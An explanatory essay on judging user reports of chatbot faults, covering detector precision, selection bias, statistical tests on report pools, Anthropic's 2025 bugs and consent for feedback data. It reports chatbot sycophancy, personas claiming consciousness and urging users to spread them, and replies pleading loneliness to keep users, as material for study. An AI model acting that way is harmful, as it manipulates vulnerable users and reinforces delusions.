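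Similarity between reports can also mislead. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-copies of one report, with small changes to the prompt, could flood a reporting system, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Claude Code had the opposite problem in the spring of 2026. According to InfoQ, users described very different symptoms because three unrelated changes had each affected different people at different times. A search for one common complaint could easily have missed all three. Statistical tests on the whole pool can help, but they also have to account for people who reported nothing.

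Some questions need expert judgement. Rerunning a prompt shows how often a chatbot gives a certain reply to a suicidal user, but a clinician has to judge how dangerous the reply is. Experts can also judge scale. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy may look minor in one person's conversation but be severe across a whole society, so the new form asks about the two scales separately.

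An investigation can also find that a complaint is partly right. In October 2025 OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints that the tool had been getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault to explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time. New features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can keep working on it, had encouraged some of these changes. The users had noticed something real, though the simplest version of their complaint was probably wrong.

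### Users checking one another

An administrator with thousands of reports may want users to do some of the checking. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a website for this purpose. They asked 45 students at a US university to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written prompts. The students filed 164 reports.

The site could show the results of two prompts side by side, which gave the students a simple control. About 74% of the reports made such a comparison. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were much better in quality. The report form asked what the student had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Deng and colleagues included the last question because a suggested fix often clarifies the user's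 objection.

They then paid 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. This measures how clear the reports were, so a clear report of a random fluke would score just as well. When a report scored badly, it was usually because it was vague. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers, but they did not test this. If they are right, a majority vote will tend to reject faults that only a minority can recognise.

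Reports also stop being independent when users see one another's work. The site offered examples of biased output for inspiration, and one student who had just viewed a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Both observations may be accurate, but the administrator learns less from ten people who report the same bias after reading the same example than from ten who each found it alone.

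### Why most alarms can be false

Software can search far more conversations than people can, but even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations contain a real fault, and a detector catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It will find 900 real faults and raise 99,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be right.

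Therefore, only about 0.9% of the detector's flags are right (its precision), although it finds 90% of real faults (its recall). Precision is so low because faultless conversations outnumber faulty ones by almost 10,000 to one.

Running a second detector on the flagged conversations can help. If it is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 810 real faults and about 1,000 false alarms will remain. Precision rises to 45%, but 90 more real faults are missed. If both detectors misclassify role-play as sincere conversation, however, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

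The detector's flags are also more likely to be right when it runs on users' reports, because users have already screened out most conversations without the fault. If the administrator runs the original detector on 2,000 reports, of which 400 contain the fault, it will flag 360 of those and 16 of the others, so about 96% of its flags will be right. The true figure would probably be lower, because people tend to report borderline conversations, which a detector is most likely to misclassify.

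### Testing a detector without reading private conversations

Staff can measure precision by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but with the detector above they would read about 111 faultless private conversations for every real fault. Akpinar and colleagues developed a way to do much of the testing on other material.

Their detectors examine only the chatbot's replies, for eight behaviours that might lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely. The researchers wrote a definition of each behaviour, with examples and exceptions. They then had a language model pose as users and try to provoke the behaviours in several chatbots, which produced 47,062 replies. A language model labelled each reply three times for each behaviour, and the researchers used the majority label. One person checked the labels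 on a selection of 644 replies and agreed with the model on 92.4% of the judgments.

In the best detector, a lightweight classifier picked out suspicious replies and a language model then examined only those. On test replies that the researchers had kept back, the detector had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. On real conversations that other researchers had collected, its precision was about 97% for replies from the study of delusional spirals described earlier, and about 76% for Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The classifier alone had a precision of only 38% on the Replika conversations. The researchers had left role-play out of the invented conversations, so the classifier had not been trained to handle it.

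These tests don't show how well the detector would perform on everyday traffic. All three collections contained far more of the eight behaviours than ordinary conversations do, and precision falls as a behaviour becomes rarer. In the real conversations, the researchers checked only replies that a detector had flagged, so they don't know how many cases it missed. Akpinar and colleagues also warn that a detector's probability scores may not be reliable outside the test data. A score of 80% could correspond to a quite different likelihood in everyday use.

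An administrator could fill some of these gaps without opening anyone's private chats. Staff could add invented conversations with known faults to the stream and count how many the detector catches. They could also check its flags against conversations that users had submitted as reports and agreed to let staff read. This second check would measure the detector's precision, but only on conversations from the kind of people who send reports.

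### Complaints about Claude in August 2025

The complaints behind Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem were vague and contradictory, but they turned out to be caused by three overlapping bugs. The misrouting bug described earlier tended to keep sending a user's messages to the wrong server once one message in the conversation had gone there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but some had far more trouble than others. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, which came from software that prepares Anthropic's code to run on Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

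Most of the usual checks did not work well. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The third bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the results depended on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Anthropic's privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed.

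Anthropic says that users' examples and descriptions of specific changes eventually helped it isolate the bugs. After finding the third bug in one model, it noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and it reversed the change there too. It also reversed the change in Sonnet 4, although it never managed to reproduce the bug there. That was sensible, because there is little reason to wait for proof when a remedy is easy and safe.

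Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't easily verify this. But suppose it is true, and a user had written in August that Claude was getting worse because the company was saving money. A reviewer who knew that the stated cause was false might have closed the report, even though the user was right that Claude was getting worse.

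### Chatbots that had "awakened"

In 2025 forums received a different kind of report, in which users said their chatbot had chosen a name for itself, often "Nova", and expressed gratitude or bliss about its new identity. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, addresses these users. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were posting about such discoveries. A colleague estimated from a count that there were about 8 a day, up from fewer than one.

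The post attributes the phenomenon to how developers train chatbots. A language model learns to continue a text by using clues about what kind of text it is, and further training favours answers that people rate highly. If someone keeps asking leading questions about whether the chatbot is secretly awake, the model is likely to continue the conversation as a story about an awakening. The chatbot's claim to be awake is therefore very weak evidence that it is. Nobody knows for certain whether an AI system could be conscious, but a reviewer doesn't have to settle that, because such a conversation would probably produce the same words either way.

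The reviewer should still keep the observation. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* dates the wave to about the beginning of April 2025 and attributes the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o. The late-March version of that model was sycophantic. The timing is a good reason to compare versions, though it doesn't prove that the update caused the wave. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes recurring features of these chatbot personas, including a preoccupation with spirals and a tendency to persuade users to "awaken" more of them. Flattery alone can't easily explain the spirals, since it is unlikely that so many users hoped to hear about them. Some users may have copied prompts from one another, which a reviewer could test by starting from a fresh account.

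The reviewer can reject "my chatbot has woken up" and record instead that a certain version, after a certain kind of conversation, claimed to be conscious and urged the user to spread the news. This report describes behaviour, so the ordinary checks apply to it. It also matters to people who don't believe the chatbot woke up. Lopez thinks most of these cases are bad for the user, although psychosis is the exception.

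The number of posts on LessWrong is a poor guide to how common the experience was. One reader asked several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong. The chatbots were probably both producing the claims and directing them to one forum.

Eight months after the first estimate, Raemon was seeing far fewer of these posts. Later, two users in one week posted a new kind of report, that Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators. Raemon still thinks this is role-play, and the request means little if the user and the chatbot have been discussing the nature of AI. But if the user has asked for help with a web app and the chatbot raises the matter unprompted, Raemon would take it seriously, though not necessarily literally. Readers can't make this distinction when a report leaves out the conversation that led to the request.

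### Wrongly doubting and wrongly confirming

A reviewer who has read fifty stories of awakened chatbots may stop taking certain people seriously. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition.

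On Fricker's definition, not every wrongly rejected report is an injustice. A reviewer who doubts a report because it gives no date or version has a fair reason, even if the report turns out to be true. A reviewer who doubts it because the writer calls the chatbot her husband may well be prejudiced. The writer could be mistaken about what the chatbot is and still be the first to notice that its tone has changed. The case of the WeAudit checkers is less clear. They may have missed some harms simply because they were unfamiliar with them, but that would still have disadvantaged the reporters.

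Fricker's remedy is for listeners to recognise where they are likely to be prejudiced and to give the speaker more credence to compensate. A reviewer could apply this by running the same quick checks on every report before forming a view of the person who sent it. The administrator could also have a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of rejected reports, to learn whether true reports from some groups are rejected more often than those from others.

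Believing reports too readily also carries risks. A developer may damage a working model by trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist, but the greater danger may be to the reporter. Suppose a man believes that his chatbot is a conscious prisoner, and the company's safety team replies that it has "confirmed" his report. The team means that it found the chatbot's words in the log, but he may take the reply as proof that he was right. Some people in delusional spirals do contact authorities, so this could easily happen. Raemon had a similar worry about a suggestion to send such users to their own website, where they would probably reinforce one another's misunderstandings.

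A reviewer can reduce both risks by treating the investigation and the reply differently. A reviewer needs little confidence in a report to justify rerunning its prompt, so even an implausible report can get a basic check. The reply needs more care. The administrator can use whatever channel it has for reporting outcomes to contributors to tell this man that the chatbot did claim to be conscious, that chatbots often make such claims when a conversation turns to the subject, and that the claim is not good evidence that the chatbot is conscious.

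## What can many reports show when most users never report?

A pool of a million responses can give a less accurate estimate than a survey of a few thousand randomly chosen users. More responses reduce random error, but they don't reduce selection bias, which depends on who chose to respond.

### Why a million responses can be worth 400

Suppose a developer asks the 100 million users of its chatbot whether the latest update flatters them, and a million reply. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), compares a survey to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. Random sampling is the equivalent of stirring, but these million users chose to reply, so their answers may not represent those of the other 99 million.

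Meng derived a formula for the difference between the average answer of those who responded and the average for the whole population:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who responded. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one response is enough. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between responding and the answer. If people are equally likely to respond whatever their answer, ρ is close to zero.

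The formula is exact because it only rewrites the error in another form. Each user gets a 1 if she responded and a 0 if she didn't. The error equals the covariance between this number and the answer, divided by f, the share of users who responded. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), the square root in the formula.

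Suppose that exactly half of the 100 million users would say that the update flatters them, and that 1.05% of these users respond, compared with 0.95% of the others. This gives a ρ of only 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the pool shows 52.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by the same amount. The usual margin of error for a million responses is about 0.1 percentage points, so an administrator who relied on it would be very confident that the true figure was close to 52.5%.

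Meng's rule gives the size of the equivalent random sample as f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which is about 400 here. For a given correlation ρ, this size depends on the share of the population that responds, f, not the number of responses. If a chatbot with a billion users received ten million responses at the same correlation, they would also be equivalent to a random sample of about 400.

A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated one about that size from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely than other voters to say how they would vote. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

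Meng could calculate the correlation because the election revealed the true result. Nobody can calculate it from the pool alone, since everyone in the pool responded. The correlation also varies with the question, so the same million responses might be a good guide to how often the app crashes but a poor one to how often the model flatters people. And the formula assumes that people's answers are right, so it doesn't account for errors from users who were flattered and didn't notice.

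When a fault is rare, the pool can miss every case even if the correlation between being affected and responding is tiny. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000, and 1% of users respond, but none of the affected users do. The correlation is then only about −0.001.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its size

Meng's formula suits a question that both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer. Only users with a complaint contribute to a pool of complaints, so the pool alone can't show what share of all users have one. But an administrator can still ask whether some group of users suffers more than average.

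*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) models an incident as one user experiencing the fault. The administrator needs to know the group's share of all users and count its share of the reports. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, it is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of at least β.

Some of that overrepresentation may come from readier reporting. For any set of users:

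reports per user = incidents per user × reports per incident

Writing this for the group and for all users, then dividing one by the other, gives:

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's incidents per user divided by the average for everyone. Relative readiness is the group's reports per incident divided by the average for everyone. The administrator can't observe relative readiness but may be willing to assume that it is at most b, in which case the relative risk is at least β/b.

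Suppose companionship users make up 2% of a chatbot's users and send 10% of the reports about flattery, so β is 5. If they report at most 4 times as readily per incident as the average user, their risk is at least 5/4, or 1.25, times the average. If they might report up to 6 times as readily, the lower bound falls to 5/6 of the average. Their risk could then be below average, so the reports don't show whether the chatbot flatters them more than other people.

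The conclusion therefore depends heavily on b, and choosing a small limit for it needs a good argument. Dai and colleagues use 1.25 in one example. That seems low for a chatbot, because its users behave so differently and because biases at successive stages of reporting multiply, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Mistaken reports are also included in the ratio of reports to incidents, so b has to allow for a group that sends more false positives.

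The group's share of users can be just as hard to establish. Applying the formula to the emotional complaints on Reddit after the release of GPT-5 would require the share of users who engage emotionally with ChatGPT, but OpenAI's figure is a share of messages. In the Reddit study, Dai and colleagues treat the high proportion of such complaints only as some evidence of how much the change affected people, or how much they felt it did.

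### Allowing for false reports

A second bound deals with false reports directly. It also gives the share of the group that experienced the fault, which may matter more to a developer than a comparison with the average. The administrator has to assume how often the group's affected members report and how often its unaffected members do, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate across all users.

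Call the multiple for affected members T and the multiple for unaffected members F. The group's overrepresentation is then a weighted average of T and F, where the weight on T is the share of the group that is affected. Solving for that share gives:

share affected ≥ (β − F)/(T − F)

In the earlier example of companionship users, β is 5. If one user in 1,000 sends a report on average, and companionship users send 20 reports per 1,000 affected members and 2 per 1,000 unaffected ones, then T is 20 and F is 2. At least 3/18 of the group, or about 17%, is therefore affected. At that share, a group of 6,000 would have 1,000 affected members sending 20 reports and 5,000 unaffected members sending 10. The total of 30 is five times the 6 reports that an average group of that size would send.

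If unaffected members report 4 times as often as the average user instead of twice, the bound falls to about 6%. At 5 times the average, false reports could account for all of the overrepresentation, and the bound falls to zero. If reviewers apply the checks described earlier to a random sample of the group's reports and find that a third are mistaken, the administrator can estimate how much of the overrepresentation comes from false reports. It still doesn't know how many affected people stayed silent.

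### Testing as reports arrive

An administrator that waits a year for a complete set of reports before raising an alarm may leave users with a fault all that time, but checking after every report gives it more chances to be misled by a run of coincidences. An ordinary statistical test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the administrator runs it once. Running it ten times, at evenly spaced points as the reports come in, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

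As a remedy, Dai and colleagues prefer a betting-style test. The administrator might start with £1 and bet on whether each new report will come from a companionship user. To test whether this group, which makes up 2% of users, is overrepresented in the reports by more than a factor of 2, the administrator sets odds that would be fair if the group sent exactly 4% of them. With one possible stake, each report from the group multiplies the administrator's money by 1.96, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.96.

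If the group really sends 4% of the reports or fewer, the administrator can't expect to make money, whatever it stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning £1 into £10 to one in ten, however long the betting continues. So the administrator can check its total after every report and raise an alarm when it reaches £10, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm.

If the group sends 10% of the reports, the winnings grow by about 3% per report on average and reach £10 after roughly 75 reports. The actual procedure starts with no stake and adjusts the stake as reports come in, so it would usually need more reports.

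Testing many groups creates a similar problem, since each group is another chance for a coincidence. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the groups. With 29 groups and an overall limit of 10%, the administrator waits until its winnings from one group reach £290. Because the winnings multiply, making the threshold 29 times as high only raises the wait in the example from about 75 reports to about 186.

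The 10% limit applies only to the mistake of flagging a group whose true share of the reports is not above the chosen level. It doesn't cover the assumption about b, so the test can correctly flag a group that is overrepresented only because its members are more likely to complain. The limit also depends on having the right figure for the group's share of users, and the basic test assumes that reports arrive independently. A popular post that prompts 200 companionship users to report on the same day would violate that assumption. Somebody also has to define the groups in advance, so the test can't flag people who use the chatbot in Welsh if nobody thought to separate them.

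Dai and colleagues tested how much the reporting assumptions matter using records of US mortgage applications from 2019, where they could see the true outcomes. They used data on about 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders and divided all applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as an incident if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They then simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report. In the second, every rejected applicant reported. In the third, those with the worst finances were the most likely to report, although the lender may have had good reason to reject them.

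The third pattern set off alarms sooner but flagged less severely harmed groups, so an early alarm can be a sign of poor reports. With β at 1.8, the betting-style test needed about 4,600 reports on average under this pattern, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.76. When the healthiest applicants reported most, the test needed about 16,400 reports, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.98.

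The test still did better than the bound guaranteed. In the third pattern, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per incident as the average, so a β of 1.8 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 0.67. Even so, the groups the test flagged were at well above average risk. When the bound fails, the reports don't prove a difference in risk, but there may still be one.

The simulation also shows that setting β too high can lengthen the wait. When the healthiest applicants reported most, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the wait from about 640 reports to 16,400. Dai and colleagues suggest starting low and rerunning the test at higher values, which is statistically valid.

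### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues also ran the test on real reports from VAERS. COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and young men are at the greatest risk. Doctors first suspected a link in early 2021 from individual cases. The researchers asked how soon the test could have identified which patients were most affected.

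They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, set the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, and processed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Regulators authorised a vaccine for 12-to-15-year-olds at about that time, so an alarm could have been useful.

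The result didn't depend on an unusually lucky order of reports. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, and in about 80 of the shuffles the test raised its first alarm within 100 reports. A cruder test with only an approximate guarantee would have flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February.

This is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and searched for nothing else. They point out, though, that the early case studies might have led an administrator to do the same. They also had to estimate how many vaccinated people were in each group by multiplying the share in each age band by the share of each sex.

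Setting β to 2 assumes that no group's unaffected members file false reports more than twice as often as the average vaccinated person files any report. If so, a group overrepresented by more than a factor of 2 must include some real cases, though the vaccine may not have caused them. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without vaccination, so they might have been overrepresented anyway. Drug-safety monitors usually deal with this by comparing reports with the historical rate of the illness. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be the rate at which the same group complained about the previous version.

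VAERS also has advantages over a chatbot's report button. Manufacturers and healthcare professionals have to report certain events, and a doctor can often confirm myocarditis. But the method can be applied to other kinds of groups. Dai and colleagues suggest testing for a bad batch of medicine by grouping patients by the batch they received. A developer could similarly group users by model version or server type, which might have helped Anthropic with the misrouting bug of August 2025.

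### When nobody knows how many people were exposed

An outside administrator may not know how many people use each version of a chatbot. Drug-safety researchers face the same problem, and a popular safe drug can attract more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on reports about an arthritis drug for dogs, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024 there were 727 reports about paracetamol and 10 about meloxicam, another painkiller, but these counts don't show that paracetamol is 72 times as dangerous.

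Researchers get round this by comparing reports with other reports. If one drug's reports mention a certain side effect much more often than other drugs' reports do, that side effect may be worth investigating. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis. It starts from a table with two rows and two columns, filled in here with invented figures for a chatbot:

| | Reports about the new version | Reports about all other versions |
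|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 120 | 100 |
| All other complaints | 380 | 1,900 |
| Total | 500 | 2,000 |

Flattery accounts for 24% of the reports about the new version and 5% of those about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 4.8. The reporting odds ratio instead uses the odds of flattery reports to other reports, which are 120 to 380 for the new version and 100 to 1,900 for the others. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 6, with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, of about 4.5 to 8.

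*Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, an analysis of reports about a drug that lowers potassium in the blood, uses such ratios to flag possible side effects. To flag one, it required at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 with a further check against chance, and a confidence interval for the odds ratio entirely above 1. The invented figures for flattery would easily meet these criteria.

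This kind of alarm is a reason to investigate. *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer* cautions that the odds ratio doesn't measure absolute risk or causation, so a ratio of 6 doesn't mean the new version flatters people six times as often.

These ratios cancel out some under-reporting. If users of the new version are half as likely to report problems of every kind, the 120 and the 380 both halve and the ratios stay the same. But the ratios don't cancel out under-reporting of a particular fault. If people enjoy being flattered and complain only about crashes, the table will understate the flattery. The ratios also can't reveal a fault that all versions share equally.

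### Publicity

Publicity can quickly change a pool of reports even if the model stays the same. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the new version's flattery, and flattered users become twice as likely to report it. The 120 reports become 240, and the proportional reporting ratio rises from 4.8 to 7.7. An administrator who didn't know about the story might conclude that the flattery was getting worse.

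Publicity about one problem can hide another. If an outage brings in 1,000 more complaints about the new version, flattery falls from 24% to 8% of that version's reports. The proportional reporting ratio drops to 1.6, below the usual threshold, although just as many people are complaining about flattery as before. The same can happen with any measure based on shares of reports, including the overrepresentation of a group.

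In the week after GPT-5's release, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over three years. About 12% of that week's posts were about prices or compared the free and paid versions. A steady problem would have shrunk as a share of all posts that week, but the number of posts about it might have grown because the forum was busier.

Users can also lose interest. Dai and colleagues interpret the number of posts on a topic as a sign of what users currently find worth posting about, which tends to be whatever is new or stirs strong feelings. A fall in complaints may mean that the developer has fixed the fault, that people have got used to it, or that the most annoyed users have left.

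The way an administrator advertises its reporting channel can also affect what people report. In their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of the leading concerns so that people can add to them. This might attract reports about neglected faults, but it could also create a feedback loop in which people report whatever is already at the top of the list. The administrator would have to record when it published each summary in order to tell these effects apart.

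### Matching the remedy to the claim

How much selection bias matters depends on what the administrator wants to claim. To show that a fault exists, one confirmed report is enough, whoever sent it. To show that a fault is rising, the administrator has to rule out a change in who reports. To say how common it is, the administrator has to know something about the users who stayed silent. The bounds above make assumptions about those users. Weighting, duplicate reports and random samples bring in outside information about them, though each helps with different claims:

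| Remedy | A fault exists | It is rising | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Adds nothing | Helps if only the mix of users has changed | Reliable only if silent users resemble those in their group who respond |
| Duplicate reports | Adds little to a confirmed first report | Helps separate more faults from readier reporting | Possible for faults that many people can see |
| Random sample | Works if the fault is fairly common | Works if the administrator repeats the survey | Works for faults users notice, if most people reply |

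An unrepresentative pool can still show a rise. If the responses overstate flattery by 20 percentage points in both May and June, the measured change between the two months is still correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by researchers who worked on a large online survey to criticism, makes the related point that Meng's correlation doesn't determine whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. But a new version of the AI or a news story can change the bias just when the administrator most wants to compare results.

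A developer can avoid much of this by releasing an update to a random half of its users and comparing the reports from both halves over the same days. If users don't know which version they have, a news story should affect reports from both halves about equally. More flattery reports from the half with the update would then be good evidence that the update made flattery worse. The comparison would still not show how many people were affected, and it would miss flattery that users enjoyed.

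#### Weighting

Weighting corrects the mix of people in a pool. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about flattery, and 500 of them are companionship users, who make up 2% of all users. If 60% of the companionship users and 20% of the others say that the chatbot flatters them, the raw result is 40%. Weighting each group by its share of all users brings this down to 20.8%.

Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. If flattered programmers are more likely to answer than other programmers, the estimate stays too high even after weighting by occupation, age or country. Weighting also can't turn a pool of complaints into a rate, because the pool leaves out users who had nothing to complain about.

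*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a large online survey in India that overestimated the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Between May and September 2021, its estimates were too high by 37 percentage points on average, even after weighting, despite a median of 25,000 responses. A smaller survey with a more careful design and a median of 2,700 responses was off by 14 points. These errors could be detected by comparison with official vaccination records, but a developer has no equivalent records of how often its AI flatters users.

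#### Duplicate reports

When several people report the same incident, the extra reports reveal something about the incidents that nobody reported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) develops a method for fallen trees and similar problems that residents report to their city. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them, and a count of reports can't distinguish the two.

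The first report establishes that the tree is there. Liu and colleagues then count how many more reports arrive before the city inspects it. Suppose 100 fallen trees each lie for ten days before inspection and together receive 50 further reports. That is 50 reports in 1,000 tree-days, or one every 20 days per tree. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the first report of a fallen tree will take 20 days on average, and there is a 22% chance that nobody will report it within 30 days.

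The researchers applied the method to more than 100,000 reports made to New York's parks department. For problems of similar type and seriousness, people in downtown Manhattan reported about three times as quickly as people in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more graduates. They also tested their estimates using reports of trees brought down by storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen.

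A threefold difference among neighbourhoods of one city suggests that an administrator should be wary of assuming a b of 1.25 for a chatbot. But the method is hard to transfer because it relies on duplicate reports, and often only one person sees a private conversation, whereas dozens can walk past the same tree. Shared faults, such as an outage or the bug that put Thai characters into Claude's answers, can produce duplicates, but a fault may attract few because it affects few people rather than because they are slow to report it. The administrator also needs some way of recognising contributors to remove repeat reports from the same person, as Liu and colleagues did with anonymised caller details.

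A developer can sometimes use a bug, like a storm, to compare how often different groups report the same problem. Suppose its server logs show that a bug put stray Thai characters in replies to 20,000 companionship users and 100,000 programmers, who sent 200 and 250 reports. The companionship users' reporting rate was 1%, four times the programmers' 0.25%. This gives some support for a limit on how much the two groups' reporting rates differ, but only for similar faults, because people who are quick to report stray characters may be slow to report praise.

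#### A random sample

The developer can learn about silent users most directly by asking some of them. If it picks 2,000 users at random and all of them answer, it can estimate the share of users who noticed flattery to within about 2 percentage points. Meng recommends giving a small, high-quality sample far more weight than its size alone would justify when combining it with a large self-selected one.

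Some of the chosen users won't answer, but a high response rate limits the error this can cause, which a large pool can't do. If 60% of the sample replies and half of those say yes, the share of the whole sample who would say yes must be between 30% and 70%, whatever the others would have said. If only 1% replies and half of those say yes, the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. It is therefore usually better to send reminders to a sample of 2,000 people than to ask every user and rely on whoever replies.

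Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 will probably include nobody who has experienced it, so the developer will have to rely on reports or log analysis. The sample would also include only about 40 companionship users, so the developer would need to sample them separately to say much about them. And people can't describe a fault they haven't noticed, so their answers may still not mention flattery that builds slowly or a comforting false belief.

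A survey can also make the ordinary reports more informative. Suppose the developer surveys random samples of companionship users and of everyone else, and 30% of the first group and 20% of the second say the chatbot flatters them. The companionship users' risk of flattery is then about 1.5 times the average. If their share of the reports is 5 times their share of users, they must send about 3.4 times as many reports per incident as the average user. The developer can use that figure to interpret new reports until the next survey, unless an update or a news story changes who reports.

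## What should users be asked to consent to?

When a user reports a fault, the administrator should ask her permission to investigate it, and ask separately before using her conversation for anything else, such as training a model. The feedback policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead let the companies use a conversation for several purposes after a single click.

### What makes consent valid

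Consent is valid only if the person has been told what will happen to her data, understands it, and agrees voluntarily, which means she can refuse without losing something she badly needs. She must also agree to a specific purpose. For example, a patient who lets a doctor take blood for a test has not agreed to let the hospital sell it.

A practice can meet one condition and fail another. Ilse, the carer in the earlier example, might read a clear notice and understand it, but her agreement still wouldn't be voluntary if the chatbot were her only help with her father and she had to agree in order to keep it. People can also be given a notice without understanding it. An administrator can easily publish one, but somebody has to ask people whether they understood it, perhaps with one question about who will read the conversation.

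### Four ways of asking

Companies usually ask for consent to everything at once, in the terms of service that people accept when they open an account. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, Google says that human reviewers read some chats and asks people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is hard to follow for someone who uses the chatbot to talk about a private problem. People often accept such notices without reading them, and anyone who rejects the terms can't use the service. One acceptance also covers running the chatbot, improving it and developing new products. It is therefore weak evidence that someone agreed to let researchers study their conversations.

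An opt-out setting is more voluntary, because people can refuse and keep using the chatbot. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic used to train on ordinary conversations only if users opted in, but it switched to an opt-out setting in September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

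With an opt-out, a company's records don't distinguish a user who never found the setting from one who thought about it and didn't mind. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, in a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names or addresses. It offered to remove or disguise the details and included a shortcut to the training setting. The students became more aware of the setting and used it more. The panel always came second, so practice may explain some of the change, and ten students can't show how many ordinary users would opt out. But if a shortcut changes what people choose, their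 earlier failure to opt out was poor evidence that they agreed.

The rating button is the hardest of these practices to defend. Even if a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Rating an answer from Claude also sends Anthropic the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores it for up to five years and, after separating it from the user's ID, may use it to do research, study user behaviour and train models. If a Gemini user has switched off the setting that saves her activity, her feedback still sends Google the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years.

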